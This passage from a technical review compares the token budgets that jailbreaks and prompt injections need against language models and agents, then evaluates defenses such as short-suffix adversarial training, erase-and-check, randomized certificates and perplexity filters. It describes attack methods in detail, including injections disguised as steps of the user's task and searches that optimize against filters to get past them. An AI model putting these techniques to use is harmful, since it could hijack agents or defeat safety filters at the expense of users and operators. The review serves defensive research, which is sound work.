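A successful attack on an AgentDojo scenario took an average of 227 attempts and \$34.90 against SecPO, compared with 109 attempts and \$5.92 against Meta-SecAlign. The median costs were lower, at \$13.20 for SecPO and \$2.56 for Meta-SecAlign.

These figures leave out the failed searches, which account for most of the attacker's effort. SecPO's 8.8 percent is seven successes out of 80. If each of the 73 failed searches used all 800 attempts, the attacker made about 60,000 attempts, or 8,600 per success. The same calculation for Meta-SecAlign, with 63 successes, gives about 325 attempts per success. By this measure, a successful attack on SecPO took about 26 times as many attempts as one on Meta-SecAlign, whereas the published averages differ by a factor of two.

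The attacks that still worked often presented the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked the agent to repair a Python installation, and a project file contained a claim that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran code with weak cryptography. The agent did both. On DTaP, a larger set of agent tasks, SecPO's model also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 cases where the attack succeeded.

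SecOPD, another new defense, trains models that reason before they answer. The genetic search succeeded against it 86.7 percent of the time with its original training injections and 34.4 percent with SecPO's. (Chen and colleagues turned reasoning off for this particular test.)

### Length in the SecPO tests

Chen and colleagues didn't test how SecPO's protection changes with injection length. Their genetic search sorts injections by length into ten groups, in steps of 64 characters (about 16 tokens), with everything above 576 characters in the last group. It keeps strong examples from different groups so that new injections stay varied, but the published success rates combine all lengths.

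The injections can be longer than 20 tokens. In one training example that Chen and colleagues print, the attacker wants an anagram of "fire". The request takes seven words, but the whole injection has 54 words, or roughly 70 tokens. It repeats the user's programming task and describes the anagram as a required check at the end.

The main evaluation of SecPO excluded white-box attacks on the grounds that filters can easily catch unreadable text. In an additional test on Llama, GCG succeeded 5.8 percent of the time against SecPO, compared with 8.7 percent against a model trained on equally strong injections with the old loss. These results are weak evidence about how many tokens an attack on SecPO needs, because GCG had also seemed to fail against SecAlign before researchers tried longer attacks and better searches.

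## Whether a jailbreak needs more tokens than a prompt injection

Researchers apparently have not yet tested jailbreaks and prompt injections on one model with the same search method, amount of computation and standard of success. Existing results rule out a simple answer, because some injections work with no optimized tokens while others usually fail even with 30, and jailbreaks vary just as widely. There are plausible arguments for each attack needing more tokens than the other, and experiments provide evidence about most of their premises.

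### The case that injections need fewer tokens

The argument that a jailbreak needs more tokens than a prompt injection is that an injection's payload often breaks no content policy, so the attacker has no trained refusal to overcome. Developers also train models to follow instructions, so a payload may work as soon as it is in the input. The argument also depends on a premise that usually goes unstated, that overcoming a refusal takes a substantial number of tokens.

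The claim that payloads are harmless fits test payloads better than it fits some real goals. When Geh and colleagues tested their retokenization attack on prompt injection, they used payloads telling the model to print offensive phrases. In one test, a user asked Llama 3 to correct a sentence about pizza, and the payload told it to print a violent three-word slogan. With the payload in its ordinary tokenization, all 30 replies that they print are refusals. With the same text retokenized, eight replies contain the exact slogan, ten contain a misspelled or slightly altered version, and only two are refusals. What had stopped this payload was safety training, and not the user's competing request. (The refusals also left the user's sentence uncorrected, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service would have succeeded without retokenizing anything.)

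Training in instruction-following helps both the user and the attacker, because both instructions are in the input. Defenses such as SecAlign make the model more likely to follow the user's instruction over the attacker's.

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a white-box jailbreak that lengthens its suffix only when it gets stuck. In each round, the attack samples several replies from the target model and picks one that is harmful and relevant to the request. It then adjusts the suffix for about ten iterations to make that reply more likely, and samples again. If it repeatedly fails to reach a suitable reply, it keeps the existing suffix and appends random tokens.

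On 40 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on every request, using an average of 13.68 rounds and 7.34 suffix tokens. On four of these models, the best earlier gradient-based attacks had an average success rate of 53.2 percent. The 100 percent rate may be inflated, because Xiu and colleagues judged success with a scorer much like the one that chose the attack's targets, so the search may have found suffixes that score well without a real success. A few requests may also have needed suffixes far longer than the average.

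But if 7.34 is even roughly right, an attacker needs only about seven extra tokens to overcome a refusal on these models, so not having to overcome one can't make an injection much more than seven tokens shorter. "Print exactly 'Hacked!'" is already about six tokens long, and a payload for an agent can easily take 30. Whether injections are shorter than jailbreaks may therefore depend more on the payload's length than on the missing refusal.

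### The case that injections need more tokens

One can also argue that an injection needs more tokens than a jailbreak, because it has to carry its own payload, compete with the user's instruction, work in a context the attacker may not know, and overcome any training to ignore it.

But a jailbreak also has to include the attacker's request. The forbidden questions in Chu and colleagues' comparison averaged about 15 tokens, more than twice the length of the "Hacked!" payload. Counting the payload makes injections longer than jailbreaks only if one leaves out the jailbreaker's request.

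An injector can also avoid competing with the user's instruction by making the payload look like part of the user's task, as when the attacker's account number appeared in a bill that GPT-5 was asked to read. This can take many extra words. In the SecPO training example, the attacker's request made up only seven of the injection's 54 words. Readable injections may well be longer because they have to get past the user's instruction, although nobody has shown that all 54 words were necessary.

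An attacker who doesn't know the context may need more computation rather than more tokens, because they can optimize the same 20 tokens against many sample contexts. Hofer and colleagues' best reusable text worked about as often against Qwen3-4B as injections written for a single scenario. They didn't report the average length of either kind of text, so their result doesn't show whether reusable text has to be longer.

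*Heads of Security* (2026), which proposes a defense based on learned attention gates, tests agents against a white-box attack that places a 120-token suffix after the payload. The attacker had $10^{17}$ FLOPs for each of 100 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The attack succeeded on 95 percent of pairs against the base model, 100 percent against a version trained against injections with SecAlign, and 90 percent against a version with the attention gates.

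At 120 tokens, SecAlign's training gave no visible protection. The 95 percent intervals for attack success overlap, at about 89 to 98 percent for the base model and 96 to 100 percent for the SecAlign version, so they aren't good evidence that SecAlign made the model easier to attack. The choice of cases probably hides some of SecAlign's benefit. The researchers kept only pairs on which a fixed handwritten attack had failed against all three models, which excluded the cases where the base model was weakest. They also counted a pair as broken if any of the suffixes saved during the search worked. The difference between the models might be larger with shorter suffixes, but the published test used only one length.

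### Results side by side

The table lists results for both kinds of attack. Rows with the same letter in the last column use the same method or come from the same set of experiments, so they are the closest matches available. Rows with a dash have no close match for the other kind of attack.

| Attack | What is counted | Model | Access | Goal | Search effort | Success | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
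| Jailbreak with GCG (Mu and colleagues) | 20 optimized tokens | Llama 2-7B | White-box | Reply without a refusal | 250 rounds | 58% | A |
| Injection with GCG (Pandya and colleagues) | 20 optimized tokens | Llama-3-8B with StruQ | White-box | Reply starting with "Hacked" | 500 rounds | 57.5% | A |
| Injection with GCG (Pandya and colleagues) | 20 optimized tokens | Llama-3-8B with SecAlign | White-box | Reply starting with "Hacked" | 500 rounds | 12.5% | A |
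| Evading a safety filter (*Claudini*) | 30 optimized tokens | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | White-box | Harmful request judged safe | $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs | 80% | B |
| Injection (*Claudini*) | 20 optimized tokens | Meta-SecAlign-70B | White-box | "Hacked" | $10^{18}$ FLOPs | 100% | B |
| Invisible jailbreak (Gao and colleagues) | 1,200 selectors | Llama 3.1-8B | Output probabilities | Reply with the top harmfulness grade | Up to 5 rounds | 80% | C |
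| Invisible injection (Gao and colleagues) | 400 selectors | Llama 3.1-8B | Output probabilities | Attacker's spam task | 1 round | 100% | C |
| Jailbreak with adjustable length (Xiu and colleagues) | 7.34 optimized tokens on average | 40 open models | White-box | Harmful, useful reply | About 137 iterations | 100% | – |
| Jailbreak with LARGO (Li and colleagues) | 200 optimized tokens | Llama 2-7B | White-box | Reply without a refusal | Up to 15 rounds | 42% | – |
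| Handwritten injection (Liu and colleagues) | 11 framing tokens | GPT-4 | Black-box | Attacker's language task | None | Score of 0.75 (limit 0.76) | – |
| Injection in a retrieved document (Chaudhari and colleagues) | 4 optimized tokens | Vicuna-7B | White-box | Negative text about a topic | 16 rounds | 80% | – |
| Injection against an agent (Hofer and colleagues) | 30 optimized tokens | Qwen3-4B | White-box | Unwanted action | 800 rounds | 23% | – |
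| Injection against an agent (*Heads of Security*) | 120 optimized tokens | SecAlign version | White-box | Unwanted action | $10^{17}$ FLOPs | 100% | – |

GCG optimizes 20 tokens in every row of set A. The injection did about as well as the jailbreak when the target model was defended with StruQ, but far worse when it was defended with SecAlign, so the defense made more difference than whether the attack was a jailbreak or an injection. The comparison is rough because the injections had twice as many search rounds and a different success test, and the Llama models come from different generations.

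Set B involves GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that reads a message and a safety policy and decides whether the message is safe. An attacker might need to get past such a filter before jailbreaking the model behind it. The attacks in *Claudini* were meant to make the filter skip its reasoning and output the verdict "safe". With 30 tokens, the best earlier method succeeded on 48 percent of 40 harmful requests, and the best agent-written algorithm on 80 percent. For injection, with 20 tokens, the figures were 82 and 100 percent.

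So injection did better with fewer tokens, under both old and new algorithms. The difference in computation is smaller than it looks, since by the standard estimate the two budgets allow about 7.5 million tokens on the filter and 7.1 million on the larger Meta-SecAlign model. (The filter gets more if one counts only the parameters it uses for each token.) But one can't attribute injection's better results to the task, because a 20-billion-parameter filter and a 70-billion-parameter assistant are very different targets, and the agents developed the algorithms for the two tasks separately.

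### The same method on both tasks

The closest evidence to a direct comparison comes from Gao and colleagues, who used invisible characters for both jailbreaks and prompt injections on the same four models, with 50 cases for each task. The table also includes their control, in which they added random selectors without a search.

| Model | Jailbreak, optimized | Jailbreak, random | Injection, optimized | Injection, random |
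|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 16% | 100% | 56% |
| Llama 2-7B | 98% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 80% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 28% | 100% | 38% |

The experiments didn't hold length fixed. The injections had 400 selectors, and the jailbreaks had two or three times as many. The jailbreaks also got up to five rounds of search and repeated restarts, while the injections got one round and one reply per case. All of this should have favored the jailbreaks, yet the injections did at least as well on every model, so injection was probably the easier task in these experiments.

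The injection also had a much easier goal. A jailbreak counted only if the judge gave the reply the top grade for harmfulness and completeness. For the injection, the user wanted the sentiment of a sentence, and the attacker wanted the model to decide whether another text was spam. The search directly raised the probability that the reply would begin with "Spam". One word could be enough, because a model pushed into saying "Spam" regardless of the text would appear to have done the attacker's task.

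The selector counts don't show how many selectors the jailbreaks needed. Gao and colleagues tried several lengths for jailbreaks and compared how much the first 1,000 search iterations raised the probability of the desired opening at each length. That test identifies a length that works well for the search, but 400 selectors might also have been enough for many of the jailbreaks.

Retokenization changes the number of tokens in a text without changing the text itself. Across three models and three sets of harmful requests, Geh and colleagues measured jailbreak success rates of 1.4 to 39.4 percent for retokenized requests, compared with 0.1 to 9.7 percent for the same requests in their ordinary tokenization. For injections, they combined 11 user requests, eight payload wordings and five target phrases into 440 cases and collected 64 replies to each. Retokenizing the payload consistently raised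 the success rate.

These two sets of rates aren't comparable. A jailbreak counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the highest harmfulness score, while an injection had to produce an exact phrase without any words from a list of refusals, so the misspelled slogans in the pizza example would count as failures. Because the payloads were offensive, the injections also had to overcome the same kind of safety training as jailbreaks, so we can't infer from them what an injection with a harmless payload would need.

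### Whether injectors face a token limit

Pandya and colleagues argue that an injector faces no fundamental limit on tokens, because context windows keep growing and text has no equivalent of the norm that bounds changes to an image. They add that a long attack will probably go unnoticed when an agent collects text from emails and web pages, and suggest that an attacker who supplies most of the context should find it easier to outweigh a short user instruction.

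They place the text directly in the model's input and treat delivery as a separate problem, so their experiments can't test the claim. An attacker who has to deliver the text must fit it within the limits of whatever carries it, which can be far smaller than a context window.

A field's length limits which injections fit in it. A single text message holds 160 characters, or about 40 tokens of ordinary English, and a standard post on X holds 280, or about 70. The "Hacked!" payload with 20 optimized tokens is roughly 100 characters long and would fit in either. Of the two agent injections that Hofer and colleagues print, the 60-token GCG version would fit in the post but not in the text message, and the 80-token readable version would fit in neither. The 120-token suffixes in *Heads of Security* would also be too long for both. All of these would fit easily in an email.

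Truncation can make an injection's position matter more than its length. If an application keeps only the first 500 tokens of each document, it removes an injection at the end of a 1,000-token document whether the injection has six tokens or 400. An attacker who knows this can move the injection to the beginning, but one that runs past the cutoff will still lose its last part, which might be the payload.

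Retrieval systems often split documents into chunks and retrieve each chunk separately. Chaudhari and colleagues' attack on such a system needs roughly 165 tokens, 128 of them to get the passage retrieved. Splitting documents into 128-token chunks could separate the retrieval tokens from the payload, which might then never reach the model. A 256-token chunk could hold the whole attack. Gao and colleagues' invisible suffixes take 1,100 to 1,600 tokens for an injection, so they would need much larger chunks. An attacker could plant several documents, but the system would have to retrieve the right pieces together.

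Human review limits the kind of text an attacker can use more than the amount. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an analysis of jailbreak defenses, cites an estimate that about 90 percent of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000. LARGO's readable suffixes had a perplexity of 69 at 50 tokens. A person reading the document would probably notice even 20 tokens of gibberish, but might accept a full paragraph of plausible payment details. Invisible characters let an attacker hide thousands of tokens from that person. If an agent processes the documents alone, there may be no human review.

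Hardware also limits white-box attackers, because the search has to process the whole context, not only the tokens it changes. Pandya and colleagues lost ten of their cases for this reason, and *Heads of Security* excluded pairs whose prompts were too long for the attack. A long context gives the attacker more room in principle, but gradient-based searches over it need more compute.

Pandya and colleagues are therefore right that there is no general limit, and assuming none is a sensible worst case for testing a model whose future uses are unknown. But the claim can be badly wrong for a particular application. An assistant that reads only 160-character messages limits each sender to about 40 tokens, however large its context window is.

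A jailbreaker has fewer of these problems because they write the whole message and don't need to hide it. Their main limits are the service's cap on message length, its price per token and any filters.

Length can still be a disadvantage if the jailbreaker wants a good answer. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) compares models' performance with and without various jailbreaks and counts the input tokens each one adds. Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce performance more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across the benchmarks. The correlation was 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.41 on a set of questions about DNA cloning, where the inputs were already very long.

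The extra tokens themselves may not cause the loss. Some of the longer jailbreaks put the request in a cipher, which the model has to decode before it can answer, and the paper treats token count as a stand-in for such complexity. Even so, a jailbreaker who wants expert help has a reason to keep the attack simple, whereas an injector who wants the model to output the word "Hacked" doesn't need it to reason well.

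### An experiment that would settle the comparison

The main difficulty is finding the same goal for both attacks. Researchers could train a model to refuse to print one harmless made-up phrase and leave it willing to print another of the same token length. They could then ask for either phrase in the user's message or in a document, which gives four conditions:

| Who asks | Permitted phrase | Forbidden phrase |
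|---|---|---|
| The user | No attack needed | Jailbreak |
| A document | Prompt injection | Both at once |

In every condition, success would mean that the reply starts with the requested phrase. Half of the tests should use a second copy of the model with the two phrases swapped, in case one is easier to elicit. The documents, the wording of the request and the distance from the optimized tokens to the reply should be the same throughout.

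For each of the three attack conditions, the researchers would optimize separate strings of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens, and test the request with no added tokens. They should place the tokens both before and after the request, because position strongly affected injections in earlier work. They would also optimize a set of injections without the user's instruction, to test whether an unknown context requires more tokens or only more search.

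When success rates are near one half, an experiment with 50 cases per task has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between them only if the difference is at least about 28 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same probability takes about 400 cases per task.

This experiment would be feasible. Suppose each search gets $10^{17}$ FLOPs, as in *Heads of Security*. Testing three conditions at seven lengths on 400 cases would take 8,400 searches, or $8.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. That is about 2,300 hours on a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ FLOPs per second. Repeating the experiment on a model trained against injections would bring the total to about 4,700 hours. Geh and colleagues report using about 4,680 processor-hours for their jailbreak experiments alone. Testing more positions would add to the total, but measuring results at smaller compute budgets would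 add almost nothing, since researchers can save the best string found so far at several points in each search.

The main result would be the shortest length at which half the cases succeed, for each task and each compute budget. If injections needed fewer tokens than jailbreaks only at small compute budgets, the tasks would differ mostly in how hard the strings are to find. A gap at every budget would be better evidence that the tasks themselves need different lengths.

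The condition with a forbidden phrase in a document would test whether the same tokens can both overcome a refusal and override the user, which neither the jailbreak nor the prompt injection literature has addressed. If the jailbreak and the injection each took eight tokens and the combination took about 16, each task would need its own tokens. If the combination also took about eight, the same tokens could do both.

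## Defenses and guarantees stated in tokens

A developer who limits senders to 160 characters knows roughly how many tokens an attacker can add. The developer can use that number to help decide how long the attacks used in training should be, or how many tokens a filter should delete before it checks a text. One such filter for jailbreaks has a proof that no suffix up to a chosen length can hide a request the filter would otherwise have caught.

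### Training on short suffixes

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to refuse anyway. Training on long suffixes takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to search for each one. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues argue that to resist suffixes with a length on the order of $M$, a model needs training only on suffixes with a length on the order of $\sqrt{M}$.

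They prove this for a much simpler system, a transformer with a single linear attention layer that does linear regression. Its input is $N$ examples, each a vector of $d$ numbers with a label, followed by a new vector whose label it must predict. The rule relating vectors to labels differs between inputs, so the model must infer it from the examples. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and can shift the vector in each by a limited distance to make the prediction as wrong as possible. These shifted examples stand in for the tokens of a suffix.

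If the model trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ shifted examples and later faces $M_{\text{test}}$, its expected error is at most on the order of

$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}.$$

Only the last term depends on the two lengths. With a length of 20 in training and 400 in the attack, the fraction is $400^2/20^4 = 160{,}000/160{,}000 = 1$. It is also 1 with lengths of 10 in training and 100 in the attack. In the first case, lengthening the attack from 400 to 800 would raise the fraction to 4, and then doubling the training length to 40 would lower it to 1/4.

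The bound omits constant factors, so it doesn't show that training on 20 tokens protects a model against 400. The training length needed could be 5 tokens or 100. The proof also assumes that the suffix is at most a constant multiple of the original input's length. A 400-token suffix would be 25 times as long as a typical 16-token request, so the constants could be large.

The bound is also loose. If the vectors come from a standard normal distribution, the full version of the bound is never below $2d$, while a model that always predicts zero has an expected error of $d/2$, whatever the attacker does. The proof therefore shows how the bound grows with length, but doesn't show that the trained model predicts well.

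Fu and colleagues trained five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. GCG's success rate had a correlation above 0.7 with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on every model, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths used in the attack and in training. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30 percent in every experiment.

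But these correlations don't establish that the square root is the right function, because if success rises with attack length and falls with training length, it will correlate with many similar ratios. The tests also include few of the lengths at which the prediction is most interesting. Only six of the 48 combinations of training and attack length have a ratio above 1, and five of those involve models trained on 5-token suffixes. For a model trained on 20-token suffixes, the ratio reaches 1 at 400 tokens, more than three times the length of the longest attack tested.

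The relationship was less consistent for attacks not used in training. On Llama 3-8B, it was statistically significant only for GCG. In some cases training had already reduced an attack's success almost to zero, leaving little variation to correlate. Fu and colleagues also suggest that training against a single attack may not generalize well to others.

The table shows the training time for Vicuna-7B and the success of two attacks that don't use suffixes, PAIR and DeepInception. DeepInception is a handwritten jailbreak that sets the request inside layers of fiction.

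| Suffix length in training | Hours to train Vicuna | PAIR, Vicuna-7B | PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | DeepInception, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 84% | 71% | 76% |
| 5 | 10.2 | 53% | 20% | 39% |
| 10 | 11.3 | 48% | 17% | 15% |
| 20 | 13.8 | 42% | 25% | 0% |
| 30 | 16.0 | 50% | 19% | 0% |
| 40 | 18.2 | 44% | 24% | 0% |
| 50 | 20.4 | 55% | 26% | 0% |

Training on 50-token suffixes took about 20 hours, around 1.5 times as long as training on 20-token ones. Shorter suffixes reduce training time modestly at these lengths, since a tenfold increase in tokens only doubled the time.

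Against PAIR, training on 5-token suffixes gave most of the benefit, and longer suffixes had no clear added benefit. PAIR rewrites the request in ordinary language, so resistance to longer strings of optimized tokens may not help stop it. The training also made the models somewhat less useful, although their answers still won about half or more of the comparisons with an older OpenAI model. Fu and colleagues trained and tested only against jailbreaks.

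### Erasing tokens and checking the rest

A suffix can fool a filter as well as a chatbot. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to label prompts as harmful or safe. GCG needed only 12 tokens to make it label every harmful prompt in a test as safe. Their defense, erase-and-check, runs the filter on shortened versions of the prompt too:

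1. Choose a maximum number of tokens to erase, $d$.
2. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
3. Erase the last token and run the filter again, and repeat until $d$ tokens are gone.
4. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any version.

If an attacker adds a suffix of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions that erase-and-check tests will be exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request by itself, erase-and-check rejects the attack, however much computation went into the suffix. The detection rate under attack therefore can't be lower than the filter's detection rate on harmful requests without a suffix.

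That rate was 92 percent with Llama 2 as the filter and 100 percent with DistilBERT. The DistilBERT figure comes from 120 requests, so its 95 percent confidence interval is about 97 to 100 percent. Neither figure depends on $d$, and calculating them doesn't require running an attack.

The guarantee only covers suffixes of up to $d$ tokens because a longer suffix can't be erased completely. With $d = 20$ and a 21-token suffix, the shortest version still contains one of the attacker's tokens, so the filter never checks the request alone. The filter may still flag one of the 21 versions, but it isn't guaranteed to.

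Getting all of those versions past the filter is probably harder than getting a single prompt past it. Kumar and colleagues also tested a variant that needs less computation because it checks only a random 30 percent of the shortened versions. It caught over 90 percent of GCG attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The version with exactly the suffix removed would be in the sample only about 30 percent of the time, so most of the detections must have come from versions in which part of the suffix remained or part of the request was missing. However, the GCG suffixes were optimized against the filter alone, so a search aimed at the whole procedure might evade detection more often.

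The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives this number for a 16-token request with 20 added tokens and $d = 20$.

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 55 billion |

With the DistilBERT filter, checking for a block of up to 20 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for up to four scattered tokens took 4.6 seconds, and checking for up to six took 28 seconds. The safe prompts in these tests averaged about 14 tokens, so longer texts would take far more time.

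Each additional check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, independently each time, erase-and-check would reject 2 percent of safe prompts with 21 checks and 41 percent with 531. Real errors aren't independent. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts to reduce false alarms. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check correctly passed 98 percent of safe prompts with DistilBERT and 97 percent with Llama 2.

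The guarantee covers only added tokens. If PAIR rewrites a request or an attacker translates it into Zulu, erasing tokens won't recover the original. The amount of text that fits in $d$ tokens depends on the tokenizer.

Kumar and colleagues tested only jailbreaks. To protect against prompt injection in the same way, a filter would have to recognize the bare payload inside a document. It would need about 19,800 checks to cover one possible block of up to 20 optimized tokens in a 1,000-token document, and nearly 200 million to cover a possible block on each side of the payload.

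### Certificates from random changes

Other certificates come from running a model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt. SmoothLLM, another defense from 2023, changes random characters in each copy and goes with the majority of the results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, gives its guarantee. If each of $N$ altered copies fails to jailbreak the model with probability $\alpha$, the defense holds with probability

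$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and an $\alpha$ of 0.7, that is about 95 percent.

SmoothLLM's developers calculate $\alpha$ by assuming that changing any $k$ or more characters of the suffix makes the attack fail. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds. The success of GCG and PAIR fell exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping straight to zero. The paper instead assumes that an attack fails with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ after $k$ changes. This weaker assumption is more realistic, but if $k$ and $\varepsilon$ come from tests of known attacks, a new attack that tolerates more changes could fall outside the guarantee. Erase-and-check avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the suffix works.

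Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, give certificates counted in tokens that also cover changes to the request itself. One version hides each token of the prompt with probability $\beta$ and measures the share of altered copies, $p_A$, that a detector flags as harmful. Suppose the attacker changes $d$ tokens. In a share $\beta^d$ of the copies, all $d$ changes are hidden, so the detector sees the same text as it would without the attack. In the worst case the attacker fools the detector on all the others, which gives

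$$p_{\text{adv}} \ge p_A - (1 - \beta^d),$$

where $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the share flagged under attack.

Suppose the defense rejects a prompt when the detector flags at least half of the copies. If $\beta$, the share of tokens hidden, is 0.9 and the detector flags every copy of the original, the guarantee covers six changed tokens, since $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ and $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. But hiding 90 percent of a 16-token request leaves fewer than two tokens on average, which is hardly enough for a detector to recognize a harmful request. Hiding fewer tokens makes detection easier, but the guarantee then covers fewer changed tokens.

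The certified lengths are therefore short. With a related method that replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them, Chen and colleagues certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. When the attacker could change only a padded region at the end, they certified a Llama 3-8B detector against an average of 6.41. Both are well below the usual 20. They also prove that no method can guarantee more using only $p_A$ and the fact that the detector's output lies between 0 and 1, so longer certificates of this type will need more information about the detector.

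Erase-and-check can cover longer suffixes partly because it rejects a prompt if even one erased version is flagged. Kumar and colleagues show that if it required a majority of versions to be flagged, erasing up to 20 tokens could guarantee protection only against suffixes of up to ten tokens.

A more recent defense removes tokens at random but always keeps those that give the prompt its structure. If such a defense keeps 10 of 100 removable tokens and the attacker has changed five of the 100, it removes all five changes about 58 percent of the time. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to certify a maximum number of changes, and also trains the model to cope with the missing words. On Llama 3, the defense reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 percent and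 kept 94.1 percent of the model's performance on harmless requests. A better attack could raise the measured success rate, and the proof covers only attacks within the certified number of changes.

### Filters on length and fluency

The simplest token-based defense is a limit on message length. It would stop a many-shot prompt of 25,600 tokens, but not a GCG prompt of 35 tokens, which is shorter than many ordinary questions. Researchers don't appear to have tested such a limit by itself as a jailbreak filter.

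Filters on fluency are more common. They reject text with a high perplexity, usually as measured by a language model. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues use a table of word-pair counts instead. They counted how often each token follows each other token in a collection of a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability of a token $w$ after a token $s$ is

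$$P(w \mid s) = \frac{C(s, w)}{C(s)},$$

where $C$ is the number of occurrences, with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The perplexity of an eight-token window is the geometric mean of $1/P$ over its seven pairs. A prompt passes if every such window stays below 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9 percent of ordinary text.

Short windows prevent an attacker from hiding 20 tokens of gibberish in a long fluent prompt whose average perplexity would look normal. But the threshold is lenient. If an ordinary pair has a $1/P$ of 1,000 and a pair that never occurs has a $1/P$ of a billion, a window with one such rare pair has a perplexity of about 7,200 and passes, while a window with two has about 52,000 and fails.

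The filter stopped most GCG attacks and most of Andriushchenko and colleagues' random-search attacks in their original form. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted both attacks to the filter. Their GCG considers only replacement tokens that pass the filter, and their random search also draws from the 100,000 most common pairs. The table gives average success on ten open models, the newest from 2024.

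| Attack | Original attack, no filter | Adapted attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt and random search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The last three attacks produce fairly fluent text by design, so the filter hardly affects them. They still did worse on average than the two adapted attacks that normally produce gibberish. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that searching token by token works better than having a language model write the attack, even when the result has to pass for natural text.

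That conclusion rests mostly on random search, which places its suffix inside a long handwritten prompt. GCG's average lead over AutoDAN is only five points, and AutoDAN did better on some models, including Gemma2-2B, where it succeeded 50 percent of the time compared with GCG's 30. PAIR did far better than GCG on Llama 3.1-8B in Wang and colleagues' later comparison. In Boreiko and colleagues' comparison, both did badly on that model, at 3 percent for PAIR and 7 percent for GCG. The two comparisons used different attacking models and measures of success, and Boreiko and colleagues gave every target a system prompt that stressed safety.

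A perplexity filter can also fail almost completely. I²-GCG, a stronger version of GCG by Chen and colleagues, evaluates each candidate on the whole defended system, including the filter. On Llama 3-8B with a perplexity filter, it succeeded 99.3 percent of the time. In a shorter run it succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when the search ignored the filter. Testing a filter with an attack that ignores it can therefore make the filter look much stronger than it is.

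Fluency filters could still force attackers to use more tokens by leaving fewer choices for each one. A length limit might therefore be more useful with a fluency filter than alone. Neither would stop a short, well-written injection, such as false payment details in a bill.

### Judging a defense by its curve

Pandya and colleagues propose that researchers test prompt injection defenses by plotting the attack success rate at several token budgets rather than measuring it at only one. With a strong defense, the success rate should rise only slightly even when the budget increases a lot.

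The increase alone can be misleading, though. When Pandya and colleagues raised ASTRA's budget from 20 to 35 tokens, success rose by 52.5 percentage points on SecAlign's Llama model and by only 7.5 on its Mistral model. But ASTRA broke the Mistral model more often at every length, so the smaller increase doesn't mean that Mistral was better defended. A useful evaluation has to report both the success rate and how fast it rises with the token budget.

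Even a low, flat curve may reflect a weak search. A likely example comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested I²-GCG on defenses that randomly alter the prompt and found that three models still refused 62 to 88 percent of harmful requests. They argue that the randomness obstructs the search without removing the attacks. They expect the true robustness of a randomized detector to be much lower, because 20 tokens is enough to write a plain sentence that makes a harmful request look harmless.

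Small technical mistakes in an attack can also lower its measured success. When the tokens that I²-GCG optimized differed slightly from those the model received, its success rate on Llama 3-8B fell from 88 to 9.3 percent. Starting each search from the same fixed suffix, instead of one found for the previous request, lowered the rate to 36 percent. An evaluation with either weakness could show low attack success at every length, and readers might credit the defense.

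Some checks can help distinguish a strong defense from a weak search. Researchers can increase the compute budget along with the suffix length, for instance from 500 rounds for 20 tokens to 2,500 rounds for 100. They can also test the same search on the undefended model and on cases with a known solution, as Carlini and colleagues did. If attack success doesn't rise with suffix length in those tests either, the search is probably at fault. A certificate, where one exists, gives a minimum level of robustness that doesn't depend on any search.

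Readers can interpret a curve only if the researchers also report how they measured it:

- The tokens they count, and the tokenizer they use.
- The positions the attacker may change, and whether these stay the same as the budget grows.
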